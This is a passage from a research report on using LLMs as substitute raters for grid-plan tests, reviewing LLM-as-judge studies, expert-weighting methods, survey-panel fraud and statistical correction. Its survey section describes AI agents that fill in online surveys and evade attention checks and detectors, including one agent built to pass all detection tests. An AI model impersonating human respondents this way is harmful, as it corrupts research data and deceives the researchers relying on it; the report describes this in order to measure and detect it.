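If the stakeholder is the general public, a rater only needs to match the average trade-off, but matching the majority's choice in each pair is not enough. The utility function from the start, coverage minus half the cost, scores a plan with a coverage of 6 and a cost of 4 higher than one with a coverage of 8 and a cost of 10. A rater that overvalued coverage by 44%, as GPT-5.4 did with longer life when it answered directly, would still narrowly prefer the first plan. A rater that overvalued it by 126%, the error when GPT-5.4 reasoned first, would prefer the second.

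If the stakeholder is a group such as rural customers, the LLM has to predict how their trade-offs differ from everyone else's, and the evidence that LLMs can do this is much weaker. A tester looking for plans that divide the public also needs realistic disagreement among the raters. Using 30 LLM personas would probably make the plans look less controversial than they are.

An individual resident or commissioner is the hardest stakeholder for an LLM to imitate. Demographics and attitudes added little in the life-story and heating studies, but giving DeepSeek-R1 five of a person's earlier choices raised its accuracy on heating from 47% to 77%. The tester should therefore ask the person to judge a few pairs of plans first and include those answers in the prompt.

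## Whether LLM judgements match those of commissioners, engineers and other experts

One way to test an LLM is to put some of a commissioner's choices into the prompt and check how well it predicts the rest. A short search found no study that does this, or that compares an LLM with utility commissioners on any other trade-off, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from law, finance, health care and exam questions about the power grid, and none of it involves a choice between grid plans.

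These studies also measure different things. An LLM may know the same facts as an engineer, grade work to the same standard as a professional, or make the same trade-offs as an official. When a SEED-SET prompt names a stakeholder without stating a rule, the test depends on whether the LLM makes the same trade-offs as that stakeholder, which has the weakest evidence. An LLM that knew as much about voltage as an engineer could still give far too little weight to cost.

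### Knowledge of the power grid

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, has built a benchmark of questions that specialists in 35 areas of the power sector wrote and reviewed. Models answer the questions several times, so the institute can report how much each model's score varies between runs. Models do clearly worse when they write an answer than when they pick one from a list.

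Behr's *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (2025) reports the scores from December 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered 63% of the hardest questions, which were open-ended. Four other models, from Google, Anthropic, Perplexity and xAI, scored between 46% and 59%. On the easiest questions, which were multiple-choice, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a B-minus.

All five models are now at least a year old, and current ones would probably score higher. EPRI designed the benchmark so that it could repeat the test on newer models.

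An LLM's gaps in engineering knowledge do less harm in SEED-SET than in most engineering work, because the simulator does the power-flow calculation and the LLM is given only the four results. But an engineer can also interpret those results, and might know that a small drop in the resilience score would leave too little margin in a heat wave, or that a difference in voltage fairness is smaller than the simulator's error. An LLM without this knowledge could prefer one plan because of a trivial difference.

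EPRI advises utilities to start with uses in which mistakes are easy to spot and do little damage, and to have engineers review anything that affects safety, reliability or compliance. In a search for test cases, a poor case does little damage because people examine it before anyone builds anything, but a mistaken preference is hard to spot because there is no answer key.

### Grading work by an expert's criteria

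LLMs look much closer to experts when the experts have already written down what matters. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 law and finance professionals, who wrote 1,100 realistic questions for a chatbot, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. Each criterion covers a single point, such as whether the answer mentions a relevant tax rule, and a grader only has to decide whether the answer meets it.

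The team wanted an LLM to do the grading, so they compared three candidates with human experts. Two experts and the three LLMs marked answers that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given to 101 of the tasks. The table shows how well each grader agreed with the experts. Macro F1, another measure of agreement, averages how well a grader identifies the criteria an answer meets and the ones it doesn't.

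| Grader | Average kappa with the experts | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini score slightly higher than the human expert on kappa and slightly lower on F1, so the result is best read as a tie.

A kappa of 0.60 would look mediocre without the last row. Researchers often treat the agreement between experts as a ceiling, because no grader can match two people who disagree. Suppose that two experts mark 100 criteria and agree on 80. A third grader can match both experts on those 80. On the other 20, any answer matches one expert and contradicts the other. If a is the share on which the experts agree, then

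highest possible average agreement = a + (1 − a) ÷ 2 = (1 + a) ÷ 2

In the example, this is 90%. The experts agree with each other 80% of the time, so an LLM that agrees with an expert that often does as well as a second expert. An LLM can do better still by giving the answer that most experts would give, much as GPT-5.4 matched people's choices between two lives better than another person did. If the answers in PRBench met about half of the criteria, an ideal grader could have reached a kappa of about 0.79. Experts also disagree partly because some of them would mark the same case differently a second time, as the radiologists did.

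PRBench is good evidence that an LLM can apply an expert's standards, but the experts had already made most of the judgements. They chose the rubric criteria and gave each a weight between −10 and 10. Other experts who reviewed the finished rubrics agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. Applying a rubric is also much easier than answering the questions well. The best of 20 models scored only 0.39 out of 1 on the hardest finance questions and 0.37 on the hardest legal ones.

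LLMs did less well in Kim, Lee and Cheon's *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026). Two people compared 120 pairs of answers from a Korean chatbot that explains health-checkup results. They agreed on 110 pairs, which gave a kappa of 0.81. Claude Opus 5.5 came close, and its kappa with each person was about 0.78. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash ranged from 0.51 to 0.75, and Solar-Pro-4 reached 0.36 with one person and 0.40 with the other.

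The two people in this study checked chatbot answers for the company that makes the chatbot and had no clinical training, so the study doesn't compare LLMs with medical experts. Their shared job may explain why they agreed so often. Part of the gap between the people and the LLMs may come from a difference in method, because the people saw both answers side by side while the LLMs mostly scored each answer separately. The study is more useful as a warning about the choice of model. A tester who had picked Solar-Pro-4 would have concluded that LLMs are poor substitutes for these two people, while one who had picked Claude Opus 5.5 would have concluded the opposite.

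### When the grader has to judge a whole ruling

Poland's National Appeal Chamber is the closest match to a utility commission in the grading studies. It settles disputes over public contracts by applying a statute to the facts of a case, and its members have to justify their decisions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three LLMs take the chamber's 2025 entrance exam, which included writing a judgement on a case. The official examining committee marked the scripts out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. Karp and colleagues then had GPT-4o mark the same scripts, giving it the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

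| Script written by | Committee's total | GPT-4o's total | Committee's mark for use of the law | GPT-4o's mark for use of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three scripts, but GPT-4o would have passed them all easily. Their marks differed most on the use of legal provisions. GPT-4o gave each script 28 points for this criterion, while the committee found that the scripts misapplied the law, cited articles that don't exist or repeated provisions from the exam question. The marks for language were much closer for the two stronger scripts, which got 7 out of 10 from the committee and 8 from GPT-4o.

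The evidence is limited because there were only three scripts, GPT-4o is an old model, and the committee knew that AI had written the scripts, which may have made it stricter. Its members said that knowing this didn't affect their marks. Bias could explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain more than 50 points on every script.

The exam also shows that a test of knowledge is a poor measure of judgement. Bielik answered 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, close to GPT-4.1's 74%, but scored 8 out of 100 on the written case. A high score on EPRI's benchmark would be similarly weak evidence that an LLM could decide a rate case.

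A pairwise test would not have shown that GPT-4o scored the scripts higher than the committee did. The committee ranked GPT-4.1's script first, Claude's second and Bielik's third, while GPT-4o ranked Claude's first, GPT-4.1's second and Bielik's third. They agreed on the better script in two of the three pairs. Such agreement would be enough for a search that needs only the order, but not for an official who wants to know whether any plan is acceptable.

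The Polish result and PRBench may differ because the Polish task was broader. A PRBench grader decides whether an answer makes one particular point. In the Polish study, GPT-4o had to decide how well a whole judgement used the law, and a fluent text can look sound until someone checks each citation. SEED-SET's rule about coverage and cost is closer to a PRBench criterion, but its instruction to balance four groups' values fairly is broader, and no expert has written a marking scheme for it.

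### Weights from an LLM and weights from experts

Many organisations already use the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) to ask experts how much each criterion should count. Experts compare the criteria in pairs and state how many times as important one is as the other. If an engineer considers coverage twice as important as cost, and cost three times as important as resilience, then coverage should be six times as important as resilience, and the weights are 60%, 30% and 10%.

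People's ratios rarely fit together perfectly, so the method includes a check:

consistency ratio = ((λ − n) ÷ (n − 1)) ÷ RI

Here n is the number of criteria and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of ratios, which equals n when the ratios are fully consistent with one another. RI is the average result for tables filled in at random, about 0.58 for three criteria. The usual requirement, which *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) also gives, is a consistency ratio below 0.1. If the engineer said coverage was only three times as important as resilience, the consistency ratio would be about 0.05 and the table would pass. If they said the two were equally important, it would be about 0.32 and they would have to revise their comparisons.

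Some researchers now ask an LLM for these comparisons. In *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025), an LLM simulates a panel of experts that weighs ten criteria for judging cyber ranges, which are practice environments for computer security. The paper describes this as an assumption, made because consulting a large pool of experts takes time and effort. The resulting weights come from the LLM rather than from experts, so they are only as good as the simulation.

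LLMs often fail even the internal consistency check. In an experiment for *CritLens* (2026), a tool that helps people find criteria in reviews, only 57.3% of the tables an LLM produced were consistent enough to pass. Passing also doesn't show that an LLM agrees with experts, because it could give perfectly consistent ratios that no expert would accept.

Some comparisons with experts have been favourable. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* introduces a set of expert-annotated legal decisions and reports that explicit AHP instructions bring LLMs closer to the experts' judgements. *One for All* (2025) reports that LLMs performed about as well as human experts on tasks such as evaluating suppliers, after further training on a small amount of data. Boresta and colleagues, who reviewed this work, say the LLMs were only moderately accurate before that training.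 The LLMs also scored the options on each criterion while the weights came from AHP, so their task was closer to grading than to deciding which criterion matters most.

*CritLens* also cites a project in which an LLM trained on agricultural documents reached a correlation of 0.99 with expert assessments. Even a correlation this high shows only that two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Suppose an engineer weights coverage, cost and resilience at 60%, 30% and 10%, and an LLM weights them at 45%, 33% and 22%. The correlation between these weights is also above 0.99, but 2 extra points of coverage justify 3 extra points of cost under the engineer's weights (2 × 60 > 3 × 30) and not under the LLM's (2 × 45 < 3 × 33). A preference test should therefore compare the trade-offs, or the choices that follow from them.

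### LLMs in several professional roles

An LLM that stands in for experts in different jobs has to keep their priorities distinct if they differ. Boresta and colleagues tested this with three copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. One played the intake staff of an outpatient clinic, one the care provider and one the scheduler. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime from 1 to 9.

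At first, the roles worked as intended. The team looked at each of the three roles under four conditions, such as a clinic with long waits. In all 12 cases, the model gave more relative weight to the criterion its role emphasised than the other two roles did on average. The ratings also changed sensibly with the circumstances. When the description showed more overtime, the importance rating for overtime rose by an average of 2.5 points.

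Over three rounds, the three copies then saw one another's ratings and revised their own. Afterwards, the expected difference between roles was clearly present in only three of the 12 cases and had reversed in six. When the copies exchanged arguments as well as ratings, the difference remained in one case and reversed in three. A simple formula that moved every rating toward the average necessarily preserved the difference in all 12.

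These results suggest that if a tester simulates a commission by having several LLM commissioners discuss each pair of plans, the LLMs could end up with priorities that don't match their prompts. Collecting their answers separately would be safer.

The team's other experiment used two larger versions of the model, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, and asked for choices instead of ratings. Each version played a patient, a physician or an operations manager and chose between plans for an emergency department. Some plans had shorter waits, and others needed fewer opening hours at a minor injuries unit. In a few extra pairs, one plan was better on both counts. The larger version always chose the better plan in those pairs, while the smaller one chose the worse plan in 6 of 30 cases, each time when the better plan was presented second.

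The 27-billion-parameter model was much less consistent on difficult pairs than on obvious ones, so testing only obvious pairs would have made it look reliable. When it was shown each difficult trade-off twice, with the order of the plans reversed, it chose the same plan both times in only 35% of pairs when answering as a patient, 29% as a physician and 61% as an operations manager. Larger commercial models may do better, but the study included no real patients, physicians or managers for comparison.

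### LLMs beside judges and the people who write to regulators

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional criminal cases, one of rape and one of violence, with those given by 123 retired judges. The LLMs' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did.

Less variation may be a fault in a preference test, although it would be welcome in a courtroom, where two people who commit the same crime should get similar sentences. If judges would give anything from four to twelve years and an LLM always gives eight, the LLM may match the average judge exactly, but its answers won't show how much judges disagree. LLMs that imitate the public also tend to give less varied answers than real people do.

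*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found something similar with the US Supreme Court. It collected 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026 and asked LLMs to vote as if they were justices. The LLMs' voting records were more alike than the justices', and most LLMs agreed with the court's conservative and liberal wings about equally often. The paper points out that many decisions are unanimous or nearly unanimous, and in those cases an LLM can agree with both wings at once.

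Rulemaking by American agencies, in which companies, campaigners and members of the public comment on a draft, is a closer parallel to utility regulation. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built from such proceedings, reports that LLMs agree with commenters less often than commenters agree with each other. By that measure, these LLMs would be a poor substitute for the commenters. But commenters argue for their own side and regulators have to decide between them, so the finding doesn't show how well an LLM would match a commissioner.

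### What a ruling adds to a preference

Researchers can compare an LLM's judgements with the thousands of decisions commissioners have left on public record, but a ruling isn't the same as an answer to "Which plan do you prefer?"

A Connecticut case shows the difference. CT Mirror reports that the electricity company UI asked the state's regulator for a revenue increase of $131 million over three years. The three commissioners unanimously approved about $23 million a year. The company appealed, arguing that the commissioners had departed from their established standards. A judge upheld most of the decision because the commissioners had provided "substantial evidence" for it, but sent two small matters back to them, including one about membership dues.

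Survey respondents don't have to defend their answers the way commissioners have to defend their decisions. A respondent can prefer the cheaper plan without giving a reason, or because they dislike the company. A commissioner who decided on either basis would risk having the decision overturned on appeal.

The law also rules out some choices that a commissioner might prefer. According to *Attorney General v. Department of Public Utilities*, a 1984 Massachusetts court opinion, regulators must set rates that allow a utility's investors a fair return. A commissioner who cares most about poor customers can't simply choose the lowest rate. A commissioner's vote therefore reflects their values, the law and the evidence in the case, and the vote alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

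That evidence can be far more extensive than the eight numbers in a SEED-SET comparison. Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity producer, has to file detailed rate cases with its regulator, and *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026) describes staff searching thousands of pages of exhibits and testimony.

An LLM might predict rulings well because it knows the law, yet misjudge how a commissioner would weigh coverage against cost when the law allows either. The reverse is also possible. A tester who wants to find plans that a commission would reject should predict its rulings. Learning what commissioners value requires cases in which the law left them a choice.

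### A test that uses past rulings

Such a test would start with disputes in which a commission chose between clear alternatives, for example two ways to improve service in a rural area at different costs. Researchers would give the LLM the alternatives and the evidence, withhold the commission's decision, and ask the LLM to predict it. Several problems could make the result misleading.

Some closed cases contain no decision on the substance. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome Classification*, found this problem in older collections of European Court of Human Rights cases. One collection's training data listed 3,549 cases in which the court had supposedly found no violation, but it had done so in only 652 of them. Most of the others were inadmissible, so the court had never ruled on whether a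 violation took place. In a utility test, withdrawn applications and settlements could cause the same confusion.

A high score can also be trivial if one outcome is very common. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,351 Chinese appeals, and the higher court upheld the original judgement in 89.3% of them. A program that always answered "upheld" would be right 89.3% of the time but have a kappa of 0. A utility test should therefore report kappa and include as many divided votes as possible. A divided vote shows that the law and the evidence left room for different views, and it lets the tester check whether the LLM agrees with each commissioner as often as the commissioners agree with one another.

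A utility test should also take the facts of each case from documents that the parties filed before the decision. *AppellateGen* gives the models new facts taken from the appeal judgement itself. A court that has already decided will tend to set out the facts that support its conclusion, so those facts may give the answer away.

The hardest problem is that the LLM's training data may include the ruling. Commission orders are public, and newspapers report the important ones. An LLM trained on the Connecticut article could reproduce the $23 million figure without assessing the company's request. Removing the company's name would help little, because a request for $131 million over three years is enough to identify the case. The safest solution is to use only rulings issued after the training data ends. The tester could also compare the LLM's accuracy on older and newer rulings of the same kind.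 If it were much more accurate on the older ones, memorization would be a likely reason.

Restricting the test to new rulings leaves few cases. If an LLM predicted 70% of 50 rulings correctly, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. With 200 rulings it would be about 6 points, but that many suitable decisions could take a long time to appear, and by then some of the commissioners would have left office.

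If a tester includes similar past rulings in the prompt to help the LLM, it might copy their outcomes instead of reasoning from the facts. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) examined this with requests that an LLM had to approve or deny under a written policy. In the experiments on public policies, one model, DeepSeek, tended to follow the outcomes recorded on the past cases under every policy. Most of the requests that human annotators judged in the study were close calls that the policy didn't settle directly, much like the cases a utility test would need. A tester could check for copying by reversing the recorded outcomes while keeping the facts the same. If the LLM's prediction also reversed, it would be relying on the outcomes.

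A model may predict a decision correctly for the wrong reasons. Namazov and colleagues trained LEGAL-BERT, an older kind of language model, to predict whether the human-rights court would find a violation, and extracted the passages that its predictions depended on. These differed substantially from the passages that legal experts considered important. Current LLMs can write out their reasons, and commissions publish theirs, so experts could compare the two. The experts shouldn't know which text came from the LLM, because one of the main weaknesses of the Polish study is that the committee knew who had written the scripts.

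### Asking former commissioners

A simpler test would replace past rulings with invented plans and ask former utility commissioners and LLMs to rate them, much as the sentencing study used retired judges and fictional cases. Former commissioners have no open cases, so they have less reason than sitting ones to refuse. Because the plans are invented, no LLM could have read which one was chosen. The tester could also tell all raters that the law permits both plans, so that they judge only the trade-off.

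Each former commissioner would judge the same pairs of plans, with some pairs repeated to measure that person's consistency. The LLM would judge the same pairs, once with only a description of the job and once with some of that commissioner's answers in the prompt. If the LLM's kappa with the former commissioners were about as high as their kappa with each other, it would be a reasonable substitute for them on this kind of question. The former commissioners' priorities may be out of date, since regulators now hear more about resilience and equity, and people who volunteer for such a study may not be typical. Still, even 20 former commissioners would provide more direct evidence than any of the studies above.

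## Whether online survey panels contain attentive people

A tester who hires 1,000 residents through an online survey company usually doesn't know who they are, unlike a tester who asks 20 former commissioners to rate plans. Some of the residents may click at random or copy their answers from a chatbot. Random clicking would make an LLM's ratings look less like people's than they are, while chatbot answers could make them look more like people's.

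### How panels find and pay people

Most online panels are opt-in, meaning people sign up themselves, often after seeing an advertisement, and earn a small sum for each survey. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) paid Americans $1.25 for a five-minute survey. *Hybrid Panels* (Romberg, Gummer and colleagues, 2026) paid people in Germany the minimum wage of €13.90 an hour. Some companies, such as Prolific, recruit and keep track of their own members. Others run marketplaces that pass on respondents from many suppliers.

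Researchers choose whom to invite to a randomly recruited panel. Pew Research Center, for example, mails invitations to addresses drawn at random from a list of all US homes, so nearly every adult has a chance of selection and nobody can volunteer. Researchers who use an opt-in panel don't know how likely each person was to end up in it. They usually weight the answers to match the population on traits such as age and education, but weighting can't correct for differences that the weights leave out.

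Random selection also gives people little opportunity to commit fraud. Kennedy, Pew's head of methods at the time, calculates that someone with five fake accounts, each completing 200 opt-in surveys a day at $1 each, could make $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and receives an average of $11 for each, so someone cheating would earn about $22 a month.

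### Careless and dishonest answers

"Bogus respondents" are people who make no effort to answer survey questions truthfully. Some are part of an organised trade. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman found that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and took surveys for money.

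In 2020, Pew Research Center estimated that bogus respondents made up 4 to 7% of respondents in widely used opt-in sources. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) suggests the problem is bigger. It reports a November 2024 survey of 11,114 American adults from an opt-in marketplace, which included four trap questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no, such as whether the person had visited the International Space Station. One in ten said they had been there, and 18% said yes to at least one trap question. A commercial screening service would have rejected nearly half of the sample. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the true share of bogus respondents, since a screen can miss bogus respondents and reject honest ones.

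The order of the answers also mattered. One question asked whether undocumented immigrants should be able to stay in the country legally, and 43% chose "should not" when it came first but only 34% when it came second. This nine-point gap would appear if 9% of people always picked the top answer and everyone else ignored the order. When Mercer removed those who had failed a trap, the gap fell to four points. A tester who shows people two grid plans should therefore randomise which one comes first, so that this habit adds noise instead of looking like a preference.

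Bogus answers distort estimates of rare beliefs the most. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes an opt-in poll in which one in five young Americans appeared to think the Holocaust was a myth. UnHerd reported that Pew put the figure closer to 3%. If bogus respondents always agreed with the statement, they could turn 3% into 20% by making up about 18% of the young sample.

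Something similar may have happened in Britain, where the Bible Society used a YouGov survey to report a revival in churchgoing, especially among the young. YouGov disowned the data in 2026 because some answers appeared fraudulent. NatCen's *No revival in sight*, based on a random sample of addresses, found that only 4% of adults under 35 attended a Christian service every week in 2025, about the same as in previous years.

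Random answers distort a choice between two grid plans less, because neither answer is rare. If 70% of genuine respondents prefer plan 1 and 18% of the panel answers at random, about 66% of the panel will choose plan 1.

Removing bogus respondents doesn't always make a result more accurate. Mercer's full sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied in the 2024 election, which Trump won by about two points. When people who failed a trap question were removed, Harris led by three points. The sample had too many Harris voters, and bogus respondents had partly hidden this because many of them claimed to have voted for the winner.

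Asking for names didn't screen out bogus respondents either. Mercer kept only the people who gave a name and address matching a registered voter's, which removed 64% of the sample. Among those left, the share who said yes to at least ten of 15 yes-or-no questions, a typical sign of a bogus respondent, rose from 7% to 12%. Most of the people who refused to give their details seem to have been honest, while some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter, perhaps someone else.

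Mercer's figures are probably too pessimistic for the better panels. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Companies that recruit their own members supplied better data than marketplaces and were the cheapest after allowing for unusable answers. Prolific, one of those companies, funded the study.

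### An AI that passes the checks

When Mercer ran the survey in 2024, only about 1% of the written answers looked AI-generated, though subtler ones may have gone unnoticed. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that a program could complete whole surveys on its own. The program used o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model. For each survey, it gave the model a randomly drawn age, education, income and other traits, and a record of the model's earlier answers to keep them consistent.

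Westwood gave the program 20 standard attention checks 300 times each, and it made ten mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also never claimed to have done something impossible, such as visiting the moon, so trap questions like Mercer's would probably not catch it. Other checks ask for something an LLM can do but hardly any person can, such as reciting the US Constitution. The program declined 97.7% of these.

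Even a few fake respondents could change a close result. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 would have been enough to change who was ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that passing one survey is much easier than lasting in a panel. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch check members' devices and track their behaviour across surveys, so a fake member would need a believable history. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction is sound. Westwood showed that the fraud is possible, but that is little evidence of how often it happens.

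### How common AI answers are

Gordon and colleagues used a detector built by Prolific to look for AI agents, programs that complete a survey without a person. They flagged 11 to 16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and at most 1% on the other platforms. The flagged answers were mostly poor, which suggests they came from older kinds of bots rather than LLMs. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector correctly classified all 125 AI-completed surveys and all 124 human ones in a trial. Westwood replied that nobody outside Prolific can verify this, because the company hasn't released the detector.

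Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) offer a more independent estimate in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They chose five tests that most commercial AI agents failed but people rarely did, such as checking for unnatural typing patterns and including hidden instructions that only software would read. They also gave the tests to people in person to measure how often humans fail them.

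| Where the respondents came from | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's rate isn't statistically distinguishable from the in-person rate. The other rates are higher than Gordon's figures, partly because a person who pastes in text can fail these tests too. The samples are also small. MTurk is the clear exception in both studies, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

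An expert who knew the tests in advance built an AI agent that was never detected by them. But the agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, and it took 22.5 minutes, compared with about eight for people. Cost may become less of a deterrent as AI gets cheaper.

A person who asks a chatbot for help is harder to detect than an agent. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) observed such help directly by comparing the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 surveys and other tasks they had submitted. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it, and that share didn't rise detectably in more than three years.

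The true rate could be lower, because all 408 people used ChatGPT at least weekly and were most likely heavier users than Prolific workers in general. It could also be higher, because most of them used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. In Romberg and colleagues' survey of 1,201 people on Prolific, 6% said they used AI to write answers or pick options in their work there.

About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Prolific's tool for detecting LLM help covers only open-ended questions, so it would not check the choices in a preference test. Longer tasks were more likely to involve AI, and 40 grid comparisons would be a fairly long task. Workers who used AI also rarely lost pay, perhaps because nobody noticed. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that they either approved or rejected, including all 60 where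 the instructions clearly banned AI.

AI use was also concentrated, with 5% of workers accounting for 64% of the affected submissions. As with fatigue, the risk is greatest in a SEED-SET run with a single rater, because that rater could be a heavy user who takes every answer from a chatbot.

Asking respondents not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin found signs of AI in the written answers of under 10% of Prolific respondents in one group, and in none of the 50 they had asked not to use it. On MTurk the share was over 80%, and disabling copying and pasting there made the data worse. The companies also have their own defences. CloudResearch, whose screening service would have rejected nearly half of Mercer's sample, asks respondents a few questions before the survey starts and checks for pasted text and suspicious devices.

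### How AI answers inflate agreement

Suppose a tester wants to know how often an LLM agrees with residents about grid plans, and the true figure is 70%. If 20% of the panel's answers come from a chatbot that always makes the same choice as the LLM, the tester will measure

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76%

If everyone chooses each plan half the time, Cohen's kappa rises from 0.40 to 0.52. The chatbot might not match the LLM perfectly, because it may be a different model or lack the tester's prompt, so the table also shows the result if the two match 85% of the time.

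| Share of answers from a chatbot | Measured agreement if it always matches | If it matches 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 70% |
| 6% | 72% | 71% |
| 20% | 76% | 73% |
| 41% | 82% | 76% |

If the same 20% of answers came from people clicking at random, measured agreement would fall to 66%. A panel with both problems could therefore produce a figure close to the true one by accident, and removing only the random clickers would then make the estimate less accurate.

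Comparing the LLM with a second person doesn't remove the bias from chatbot answers. Suppose two genuine respondents agree 65% of the time and the LLM agrees with a genuine respondent 70% of the time, a lead of five points. If 20% of the panel's answers come from chatbots and always match the LLM, two randomly chosen panel members would agree 68% of the time (0.64 × 65% + 0.32 × 70% + 0.04 × 100%). The LLM's measured agreement would be 76%, so its lead would grow to eight points.

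Chatbot answers have only a small effect on measured agreement at the rates researchers have found on Prolific. In the life-story experiment, which recruited people there, GPT-5.4's direct answers matched 66% of their choices, while a second person's matched 61%. Even if 6% of the human answers had come from a chatbot that always agreed with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 would still have matched about 64% of the real people's choices. A similar result from MTurk would be much less convincing.

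### Panels that are harder to fake

Experts are the easiest raters to verify if the tester contacts them directly. An open link doesn't work, even for a survey on a specialised subject. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a foot care survey that researchers advertised through professional networks and social media in 2025. They expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses. A tester who wants utility commissioners or grid engineers should write to named people at their official addresses, though a panel of commissioners would still be small.

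A tester can supervise sessions with members of the public. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 211 people in person, which shows that this is feasible, but it takes staff time. Supervising 100 residents one at a time, for 20 minutes each, would take about 33 hours. Gordon told Retraction Watch that in-person samples also tend to be less diverse than online ones.

Randomly recruited panels are larger and more representative. In January 2026, Pew invited 9,302 members to one survey and 8,512 responded, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology*. At an average of $11 each, the rewards would total about $94,000, and recruiting people by post adds to the cost. Members could still ask a chatbot for help, and Kennedy notes that some randomly recruited polls have been badly wrong in recent elections because of poor weighting.

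Even a panel of 9,302 people contains few from any one place. A utility that serves 1% of Americans would have about 93 customers on it. The panel would also be slow if it had to vote on each pair of plans before the software picked the next. In a 40-comparison run, the first ten pairs could go into one survey, but the other 30 would each need their own. Pew's January survey was open for a week, so 31 surveys of that length would take about seven months.

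## Correcting LLM ratings with a small human sample

A human panel could judge 200 pairs of plans in a single week-long survey, although the same panel would need about seven months to steer one run of 40 comparisons. Two hundred pairs are too few for a large search, but they may be enough to measure how far an LLM's answers are from people's. Researchers have procedures for correcting an LLM's results with such a sample, and for testing whether an LLM should replace human raters at all.

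### Subtracting the LLM's average error

Survey statisticians have long combined a cheap, imperfect measurement of many cases with an accurate measurement of a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended this idea to the predictions of machine-learning systems. An LLM rates a large set of items, and both people and the LLM rate a small random sample of the same kind of items. Then

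corrected average = LLM's average on the large set + average of (human answer − LLM answer) on the small set

Suppose that in every pair, plan A has better coverage and plan B is cheaper. The LLM chooses plan A in 62% of 10,000 pairs. On another 200 pairs, the LLM chooses plan A 60% of the time and people choose it 52% of the time. The LLM chooses plan A 8 points too often, so subtracting 8 points from 62% gives a corrected figure of 54%.

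The corrected estimate is two points above the panel's own 52% because the LLM chose plan A in 60% of the 200 pairs but 62% of the 10,000. The small sample probably happened to contain a smaller share of pairs in which plan A was attractive, and the extra two points adjust for that. If the LLM is biased towards plan A by the same amount everywhere, the bias cancels out because it raises both LLM percentages equally.

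The variance of the corrected average has one part for each sample:

variance = (variance of human answer − LLM answer) ÷ n + (variance of LLM answers) ÷ N

Here n is 200 and N is 10,000. If choosing plan A counts as 1 and choosing plan B as 0, the difference between the two answers is 0 when the person and the LLM agree, and 1 or −1 when they don't. Suppose they disagree on 14% of the pairs. The variance of the difference is then 0.14 − 0.08² = 0.134, and the standard error is √(0.134 ÷ 200 + 0.236 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.026. The 200 human answers alone would give a standard error of 0.035. Without the LLM, a tester would need about 360 human answers to reach 0.026, so the LLM's 10,000 answers add as much precision as about 160 more human answers.

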